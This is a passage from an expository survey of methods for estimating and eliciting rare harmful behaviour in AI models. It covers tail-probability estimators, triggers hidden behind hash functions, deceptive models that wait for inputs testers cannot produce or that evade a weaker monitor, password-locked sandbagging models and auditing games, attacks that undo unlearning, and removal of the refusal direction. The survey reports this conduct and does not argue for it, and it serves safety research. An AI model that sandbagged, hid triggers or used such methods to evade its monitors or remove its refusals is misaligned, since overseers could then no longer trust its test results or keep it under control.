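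In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives an example of how testers might build D. In the example, a model checks the dates in the news articles it reads and behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old articles probably won't trigger the abnormal behaviour, because other details will be out of place. The testers don't know who will be president in 2032, but they can fill in the name at random, along with every other detail they are unsure of. Nearly all the resulting articles will look fake, but one combination might be realistic enough to trigger the behaviour.

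An estimator with access to the network might then find three neurons that each detect one of these details, and identify that the harmful branch runs when all three fire. It would not need an example of an article that makes them all fire. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

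The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

### Two estimators that search for inputs

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on a much simpler problem, the probability that a model gives its highest score to one chosen token, t, after a random prompt. Two of their methods use importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce t and then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces.

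Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common at each position in the prompt. If p_i(x_i) is the original probability of token x_i at position i, its new probability is proportional to

p_i(x_i) × exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

Here s_i(x_i) is an average gradient, which approximates how much the score of t would rise if x_i stood at position i. The constant T sets how strongly the method favours tokens with a high s_i. The average has to run over prompts from the new distribution, which depends on the average, so ITGIS repeatedly draws a batch of prompts, updates the average gradients and adjusts the distribution. The method treats positions separately, so it misses combinations of tokens. It would do badly, for instance, if t scored highly only when the last two tokens of the prompt were the same.

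Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts instead. Its proposal gives prompt x a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the score of t after x. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk from prompt to prompt. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in the right proportions in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that optimises prompts to defeat safety training. They note that any method of attack can become an estimator in this way, as long as testers can compute the probability ratios.

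### Two estimators that extrapolate from activations

ITGIS and MHIS return zero if they never find a prompt that produces t. Wu and Hilton's other methods can give a positive estimate without such a prompt. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, measures how far the score of t falls below the highest score on each of many random prompts. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often t would have the highest score.

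Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the last list of activations, v, which the network converts into token scores. It collects v for n random prompts and rescales the results, a step called whitening:

u = A^-1 (v − μ),

where μ is the average of v and A is a matrix chosen so that AAᵀ equals the covariance matrix of v. After whitening, the components of u are uncorrelated. QLD then chooses a direction d and splits each u into a part along d and a remainder:

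a = d(dᵀu) and b = u − a.

Now it assumes that a and b are independent. If they are, the a from one prompt can be combined with the b from any other, and n real samples yield n² synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make t the top token:

(1/n²) × number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ lies in S,

where S is the set of whitened activations at which t has the highest score. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion pairs, and sorting lets a computer count the successful ones without checking each pair.

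The gain is largest when a and b contribute equally to the behaviour. QLD then needs roughly 1/√p samples for a behaviour of probability p, where direct sampling needs 1/p. For a probability of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If only a matters, pairing the samples doesn't help. Wu and Hilton therefore point d at the shortest whitened vector in S, which would be the most likely activation to give t the highest logit if activations followed a bell curve.

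Whitening removes the correlation between a and b but does not make them independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias when the activations are not jointly Gaussian. For example, let a be a standard normal variable and let b be a² − 1. The two are uncorrelated, although a determines b. Suppose t wins when a is above 3 and b is above 8. Both conditions hold whenever a exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. Mixing values of a and b from different prompts gives an estimate of 0.00135 × 0.0027, or about 3.6 in a million, which is about 370 times too low.

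### The 2024 experiment

Wu and Hilton ran three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words in random order. In every distribution, tokens at different positions were independent. Running a model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution gave the true probabilities, apart from some noise, since a token with a probability of 10^-9 would turn up only about four times.

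For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method then had a budget of about 2^16 (65,536) model calls per estimate, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Penalising underestimates more suits safety testing, where they are the more dangerous error. The table gives each method's average penalty over the eight distributions, after Wu and Hilton recalibrated it on tokens of known probability.

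| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for direct sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. Importance sampling had the lowest error at every model size. On the four-layer model, Wu and Hilton's second error measure implies that MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5, QLD by about 9 and the constant guess by about 14.

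QLD and ITGIS got worse as the models grew, while MHIS held steady. Wu and Hilton think larger models are harder to approximate with the linear effects ITGIS relies on. QLD improved when they gave it many more samples, but levelled off before matching the search methods. They attribute this to the independence assumption, because more samples would have fixed the other likely problem, an uneven split between a and b.

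This was an early trial on tiny models, and the behaviour was a single token that a simple filter could block. None of the models had a hidden aim, so the experiment tested the estimators but not the claim that a deliberate model would stand out.

### Probabilities that no search can reach

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because some networks should defeat any search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of a chosen output as zero. Someone who recognised the function could treat its outputs as random and immediately estimate the probability as 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

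A model could use a hash function to hide a trigger. Suppose its harmful branch runs only if the hash of the prompt begins with 60 zero bits. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 prompts to trigger the branch once, and gradients would not help, because a small change to the prompt scrambles the hash. An analyst who found the branch in the network could estimate its probability as 2^-60 without sampling. Hilton hopes that developers could then remove the branch.

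However, such an estimate partly reflects the analyst's ignorance. The Alignment Research Center describes a function that is equally likely to return 0 on all N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, with no feasible way to tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input returns 1 is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. The estimate is useful for weighing expected harm, but it does not show whether a harmful input exists.

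### What researchers achieved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the "matching sampling principle" set out in *Competing with sampling*. This is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a network's average output, an estimator that uses the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of compute. The estimator can be given an explanation of that structure about as long as the network's list of parameters. The explanation is input for an algorithm, and humans don't need to understand it.

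ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic". Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a function of n bits averages 0, but 100 random inputs all return 1. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because the analysis provides no structural reason to expect the same result on unchecked inputs. Because it doesn't generalise from samples, the estimator performs poorly when it lacks a good explanation. But this is also why ARC wants such methods for models that might behave well only on the inputs that testers try.

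The main success so far is on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplication with a fixed nonlinear function. (A different Wu, Gabriel, ran the 2024 experiment.) The 2026 method starts with statistics of the input distribution, including means, covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and for a fixed number of layers, it matches the accuracy of sampling while reducing the running time by a factor equal to the network's width.

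The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that an internal value would exceed 3 in networks of width 256, with about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. The error stayed below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, at which that many samples would almost certainly have included no such event. The method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

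However, the method's advantage shrinks with depth. When estimating average outputs, its best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Training is a bigger problem, because it creates structure that the method ignores. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough even to match sampling on one 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small models.

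ARC has also invited outsiders to work on the problem through a contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, entries for the second phase closed on October 17, 2026. The networks had 16 layers of 1,024 units, and the computing limit for each network was equivalent to roughly 65,000 ordinary runs.

Other researchers have used the internals of full-size language models to guide a search for rare events. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model and use its internal representations to periodically shift the sampling budget towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. On safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. Unlike QLD, it depends on some of its answers reaching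 the event.

A good guide for such a search is hard to train. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that it will end in the event. Before the first token, that score is the same probability the tester is trying to estimate. The score is also hard to learn from examples, because an event with a probability of one in a billion yields about one example per billion runs.

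### Inputs the testers cannot anticipate

Even a perfect estimator would estimate the behaviour's probability only under the distribution D it was given. Testers can widen D by adding noise to ordinary prompts, and in the limit, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs contains every trigger. But most of those triggers might be gibberish that the model would never receive in practice, and the realistic ones could have almost no total probability.

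ARC concedes that a deceptive model could exploit this by waiting for one particular input that it expects to see and the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone will eventually solve. If the solution is 1,000 bits long, a random guess is correct with a probability of about 10^-301. A uniform distribution gives the trigger some weight, but far less than the accidental rate of 10^-150 in the earlier example, so the deliberate model would no longer stand out. D must give the trigger more weight than the accidental rate, which is a stronger requirement than "some probability".

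Hilton suggests that testers might describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. For example, they could ask about "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and an estimator might work with that description. The same approach could cover the solutions to a puzzle, but only if the testers think of the puzzle first. For the remaining cases, ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does, but does not yet have a method for this.

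Testers have to rely on data to estimate how often ordinary prompts occur. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, accepts this for requests for homework help. It argues that relying on data is safe here because training has optimised the model to look good, and perhaps to fool its developers, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way. That seems right for homework questions, but it does not hold for attackers, who choose their prompts because testers have missed them.

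### Detectors that miss catastrophes or invent them

The estimate also depends on the classifier C, which determines what counts as a catastrophe. ARC's default plan for C is to use a weaker, trusted AI system to check the stronger model's proposed actions. The weaker system would have extra time and could question the model and run experiments.

A detector that misses most catastrophes can still be useful. If it catches one in a thousand, the deliberate model's detected rate over D falls from 10^-12 to 10^-15, which is still far above the accidental rate. But if the stronger model can find a harmful action that the detector never flags, and can tell that it has found one, it can take that action and get the same estimate as a harmless model.

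False alarms can also erase the huge gap that made crude estimates good enough to tell a harmless model from a deliberately harmful one. Image classifiers make confident mistakes on some peculiar images, and a catastrophe detector may likewise flag some peculiar but harmless plans. Suppose it does so once in a billion inputs for either model. The estimate is then 1.000 in a billion for the harmless model and 1.001 in a billion for the deliberately harmful one.

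ARC hopes to close such gaps by distinguishing actions that look safe because they are safe from actions that the model designed to look safe. The *Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

### Errors that compound across layers

One natural way to estimate a probability from the network itself is to approximate the distribution of activations at the first layer, use that to approximate the distribution at the second, and so on up to the output. ARC considers this framework fundamentally flawed because each approximation discards information about how the network computed its activations.

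Its example uses a function h that returns 0 or 1 in a pattern too complicated to predict. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. A layer-by-layer model cannot predict h, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates the probability at 50%.

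Errors of a factor of two compound when a network makes many such comparisons. If it made 40 of them with 40 different functions, and acted harmfully when all of them agreed, it would always act harmfully. An estimate that treated the comparisons as independent would put the probability of harmful behaviour at 2^-40, or less than one in a trillion. A single run of the model would reveal this mistake. It would be much harder to notice if the comparisons came after a rare trigger, because direct sampling would then find no harmful behaviour either.

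Modelling all the layers together would solve this problem but create another. If the estimator considers only combinations of activations that real inputs can produce, it can give the behaviour a positive probability only if some real input triggers it, and determining whether one does may be infeasible. If the estimator also allows impossible combinations, a network that checks whether its own activations are consistent can make the estimate meaningless. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary statistics without specifying a full distribution over activations, as Wu and colleagues' method does for random networks.

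### Computational hardness and what training "knew"

No estimator can be accurate on every possible network in a reasonable time, unless a long list of famously hard problems turn out to be easy. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas such as

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

If the variables are set to true or false at random, each of the formula's three clauses holds with probability 7/8. Assuming independence gives a probability of (7/8)^3, or 67%, that the whole formula is true, but the correct probability is 62.5%. For long formulas, computer scientists widely believe that even approximating this probability is computationally infeasible in the worst case. A network could contain such a formula and act harmfully whenever an input made it true.

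ARC's reply begins with random formulas. If the signs in each clause are random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average probability for a formula with C clauses, so it is a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing else about the formula. The estimate fails when somebody has chosen the formula for a purpose. For example, if 1,000 clauses all contain x1 without a "not", setting x1 to true satisfies every one of them. The formula is then true for at least half of all assignments, while the estimate is about 10^-58.

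Trained networks are not random either, but ARC argues that estimation is easier for them because training selected their weights using a limited amount of computation. If training built in a tendency to act harmfully, then some process using that much computation had the information needed to notice it. An estimator therefore doesn't have to solve the hard problem in general, only to incorporate the information that training used. ARC imagines a second process, run alongside training, that starts with the estimate for a random network and revises it each time training adds structure. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this process would need about as much computation as training itself, roughly doubling the total.

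The reply is plausible for deliberate behaviour, which needs machinery that training would have to build. It is much less convincing for failures that arise by coincidence, because training did not shape the model to produce them. It also rests on informal ideas. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and the *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. Its author thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

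If the reply is right, it matters who does the estimating. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. Analysing a finished network would not help if its weights were scrambled this way, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. A developer could do that, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights would need either a record of the training run or a different kind of test.

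## The view that absence must be tested by trying to bring the behaviour out

An auditor who receives only the finished weights can try to bring out the behaviour by rewording prompts, steering the model's activations or training it a little further. People who think absence must be tested this way object that even an exact tail-probability estimate describes only what a model does under one set of conditions, while the developer wants to know what it can do.

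### Why a low frequency cannot show inability

A tester who infers inability from a low frequency is assuming that a capable model would show the behaviour more often. This assumption is often reasonable for a model that has only learnt to predict text. Safety training makes it false by design, because it rewards refusals. After such training, a model that can produce the behaviour but has learnt to withhold it is as likely to show a frequency of one in a billion as a model that can't produce it.

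In the extreme case, a model gives a weapon recipe only when the prompt contains one particular string of 20 tokens. Direct sampling will almost never draw that string, and no existing method can estimate probabilities that low in a full-size language model.

But someone may know the string that triggers the behaviour, and a person with access to the weights may be able to bring it out without the string. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, whose cars hid their high emissions from inspectors. The inspectors' measurements were accurate for the test conditions.

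### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Natural cases of hidden ability are hard to study because nobody knows how much the model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a known hidden ability. They took a strong model and a much weaker one, collected answers from both, and trained a copy of the strong model on two kinds of example:

- prompt x, with an answer from the weak model
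- password + x + password, with an answer from the strong model

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. The model performs about as well as the strong model when given the password and about as well as the weak model otherwise. The experimenters can then try to recover the strong performance without the password, and they know how well the model would perform if they fully succeeded.

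They did this for four main tasks, using separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test. The demonstrations were correct answers from GPT-4, reference explanations or the official answer key, depending on the task.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the ability |
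| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the ability |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few help, but no number tried reached the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

Training on one demonstration here means training on the same worked answer many times. On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

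The result for code critiques matters most for claims of absence. With the password, the model explained errors better than it did after any amount of training on the reference explanations. The strong model had learnt the task partly by trial and feedback, and had become better at it than a model that imitates the references. Training on the strong model's own critiques instead almost closed the gap. An auditor would not have those critiques, and so would have underestimated the model's ability.

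Poor demonstrations caused the same problem on other tasks. Training on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, brought the locked models above Llama-7B's level but often left them far below their full ability, however many answers the experimenters used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3's weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

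### How far one unlocked skill unlocks others

An auditor rarely has demonstrations for every dangerous task, so it matters whether training on one task restores abilities on another. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch worked as well as demonstrations from all branches. A model with locks on both coding and mathematics recovered both skills after training on either. This generally held even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were initially weaker. Transfer between subjects in the multiple-choice test was less consistent.

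All these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check this, the experimenters trained tiny models of 18 million parameters from scratch on chains of simple functions, with the lock present from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, so the lock was somewhat deeper, but the number needed was still small.

### What reinforcement learning needs

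An auditor who has no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues used a method called expert iteration, in which the locked model attempted 640 problems and was trained on its 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code critiques, provided that the weak model the locked model imitated was good enough to succeed occasionally. It did poorly on mathematics with Pythia-1B as the weak model, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, the training had nothing to reinforce.

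Reinforcement learning runs into the same difficulty as direct sampling. If the locked model solves one problem in a hundred, each round of 640 attempts contains about six correct answers to learn from. If it solves one in a million, the whole run of 32,000 attempts has a 3% chance of containing even one correct answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify an uncommon behaviour, but it is a poor way to search for the extremely rare behaviours that tail-probability methods are meant to measure. Even a few mediocre demonstrations can help by raising the success rate before reinforcement begins.

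The 2024 study used models of about seven billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their locked models had been specially trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out. A skill learned incidentally could be harder to bring out.

### An auditing game in 2025

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with larger models and an opponent who was trying to fool the testers. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were underperforming. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did so on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges that required tools. The other three did not underperform, but two had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

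For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, and its report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. The team had tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, and Cedar's scores rose less than those of an honest model. Even unrelated prompts raised some scores, so the team could not tell whether a higher score came from a hidden ability being brought out or from ordinary variation.

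The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct demonstration per task raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified Cedar. The team missed Oak because they ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking challenges, and demonstrations from other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, and its hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points. Overall, the blue team classified two of the five models correctly.

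Oak is a counterexample to the easy transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found. Training on one task may remove a broad lock entirely, but a narrow lock can stay in place until the auditor trains on the right task. This is a serious limitation when nobody can safely demonstrate the behaviour, because the auditor will often have to train on a harmless substitute. The type of training also matters. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests raised none of their scores, presumably because Cedar and Oak hid their ability by answering badly rather than by refusing.

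Even when elicitation succeeds, part of any gain may be new learning. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, far less than the demonstration did, and training raised some honest models' scores by about 10 points.

### Testing whether unlearning worked

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which is called unlearning. This is a natural test case because the developer explicitly claims that the knowledge is gone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge that could be misused. They tested 65 resulting models with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the activations or the weights.

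A multiple-choice test measured the knowledge. Guessing scores about 25% on this test, and the original model scored 70%. The table shows the best model from each of four methods. Its last column gives the score on a separate conversation test, where the original model scored 78%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best change to the model | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
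| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 76% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 68% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 12% |

A tester who used only input attacks on the first model would have seen its score rise from 26% to 28% and might have certified that the knowledge was gone. A small change to the same model brought the score close to the original 70%. The only method that largely withstood fine-tuning also left the model barely able to hold a conversation. For the other methods, recovery took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. It is a separate question whether so little training could have taught the material afresh. All the models were also derived from one fairly small model.

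Che and colleagues argue that changing the model is informative even when users will only send it prompts. An attack on the weights can provide a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings for loads several times greater than they expect. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that it kept secret from most of the researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. So if fine-tuning fails, a clever prompt will usually fail too, although the five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed.

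### What steering can release

Steering is useful evidence because it can bring out a behaviour without giving the model any examples of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. The models answered many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused when this direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

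The researchers found the direction without using any harmful answers, so they can't have taught the models what those answers contained. Refusal training had suppressed the harmful behaviour in these models without removing the ability. A low rate of harmful answers before the intervention therefore reflected the models' tendency to refuse.

The same study shows how easily a tester can underestimate what a model can do. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from Llama-2 70B and gave the model 159 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the model's default system prompt and 62.9% of the time without it. A tester who tried only the default prompt could have reported that removing the direction had very little effect.

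Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal and related behaviour, including refusing a dangerous request, declining a task the model can't perform and asking for missing information. The directions for these types typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories.

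*Minionese* (2026) describes two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it, so a model can still recognise a request as harmful while complying with it. If refusal has several components, removing one and seeing no change doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, because the others may still be suppressing it.

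Steering is also limited in practice because testers usually need runs that show the behaviour to find a direction, and they have no such runs for a behaviour they have never seen. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses this problem in password-locked models by writing the opening of the model's answer for it, which partly recovers the hidden ability and gives testers something to compare. This works only if part of the ability is already accessible.

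Steering can sometimes detect an ability that ordinary prompts don't yet bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on synthetic pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. For part of training, the prompt failed but steering the model's internal representations produced the right picture. With more training, the prompt worked too. The result shows that a model can have an ability before prompts bring it out, but these were toy models that drew shapes, so it doesn't show how common this is in language models.

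### What a failed attempt supports

If prompting, steering and fine-tuning all fail to bring out a behaviour, the result is informative, but the tester has to state the conditions under which they failed. Suppose the blue team had trained a model on the hacking challenges and seen no improvement. It could have certified that a team of three or four people, with 80 hours, access to the weights and up to sixteen correct demonstrations, did not raise the model's score on those challenges. These conditions matter because the results would have been different with better demonstrations for the code critiques, more time for Oak and a different method for the unlearned models.

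A small increase in effort can also change the verdict. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model to withhold software flaws. The model revealed at most 14% of them after up to 384 steps of unrelated training, but 40% after 512 steps.

The less often a method misses abilities the model has, the more a failure should lower the tester's suspicion. If the method misses one hidden ability in ten, and never produces one the model lacks, a failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten. A suspicion of 50% falls to about 9%. If a second method with the same error rates, independent of the first, also fails, the suspicion falls to about 1%.

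However, different methods are rarely independent. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked. Eleven failed attacks on one model are therefore much weaker evidence of absence than eleven independent failures would be.

Locked models let testers measure the miss rate, because the experimenters know what is hidden, but the available samples are still small. In the final auditing game, a single demonstration fully recovered the abilities of both locked models. Two successes out of two still allow a miss rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives the ceiling after a clean run of samples. To lower that ceiling to 3%, testers would need about a hundred locked models without a miss. They would also have to assume that the locks resemble whatever holds back an ability in a real model.

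Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may perform best with strategies no human would demonstrate, so training it to imitate people could make it perform worse. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Experiments with password-locked models are also limited, because they can only test whether elicitation reaches a level of performance that the experimenters have already seen.

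### Budgets and the charge that the test never ends

Critics can object that this standard is impossible to meet, because after every failed attempt somebody can say that a better prompt or another week of training would have worked. Nobody could then certify a model, and a developer would have no reason to stop testing at one point rather than another.

Developers do best to set the testing budget before testing begins and to base it on the people they are worried about. Redwood Research describes the testers as stand-ins for a human adversary, so they need at least as much labour and skill as that adversary. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If that team can't bring the behaviour out, the terrorists probably couldn't either. The certificate doesn't cover a government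 with a thousand specialists, which is acceptable if the developer handles that threat in another way.

The changes a test should permit also depend on the adversary. For a closed model, the test should permit prompts and whatever fine-tuning the company sells. If the weights are public or might be stolen, it should also permit steering and unrestricted training.

Attackers improve, so a red-teaming budget that is sufficient now may later be too small. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods advance, which keeps the red team level with attackers who read the same publications. This works as long as the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still restrict it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict the model if a repeat test fails. The red team would also have to match the whole research community working over many years, and Redwood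 doubts that any developer could assemble such a team.

Common measures of effort, such as person-hours, demonstrations or training steps, would make budgets easier to compare. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures effort by the number of parameters the tester trains. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. *Bits That Count* measures the information a model absorbs, and reports that a few bits from one example can be enough to unlock much of an existing ability. Both results suggest that even a modest budget can reveal a lot. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defences and scoring rules in one toolkit, so different testers can run the same attacks.

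A developer that wants a clean result could still abuse a fixed budget by hiring a weak team, choosing poor demonstrations and stopping on schedule. One safeguard would be to include a few locked models among those tested, without telling the testers. If the team doesn't bring out the locked behaviour, its failure to find anything in the real model is weak evidence of absence.

The comparison with an adversary's labour works less well when the model itself is the suspected adversary. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests might show its full ability in use without any human effort, as soon as it sees signs that the test is over. Redwood Research treats this as a different kind of elicitation, in which the tester has to argue that training would have removed the underperformance. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model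 holds back only on a test task that involves colluding with another AI system, the training doesn't cover the relevant behaviour, and more hours on the same five tasks would not help. The developer would need demonstrations of collusion, or independent evidence that the model is not yet capable of such selective deception.

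## Whether a near-zero estimate can be trusted

A steered or fine-tuned model that readily shows a behaviour can prove that the ability exists. A tester can also use it as the proposal for importance sampling, to estimate how rare the behaviour is in the original model. A few hundred answers can then produce a figure such as one in a billion. Before relying on that figure, a developer needs to know how it could be wrong, especially whether it could be far too low.

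### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues use this approach to estimate the chance that a fixed request gets a harmful answer. Their unsafe version of the model relies on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Wherever the network computes a list of activations h, they subtract some of the part that lies along the refusal direction r:

new h = h − λ(r·h)r, with λ between 0 and 1.

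At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the direction is removed. The experiments on flattery and made-up facts, unlike those on refusals, add a steering vector for the trait.

Each harmful answer y from the steered model gets the weight p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the steered model does, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. A few such weights can dominate the average and make the estimate erratic.

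Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They can draw each token from the original model with probability α and from the steered model otherwise. They can also use the steered model for only the first few tokens and then switch back to the original. After the switch, both probabilities are the same for every token, so the rest of the answer doesn't change the weight. Switching suits refusals because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses.

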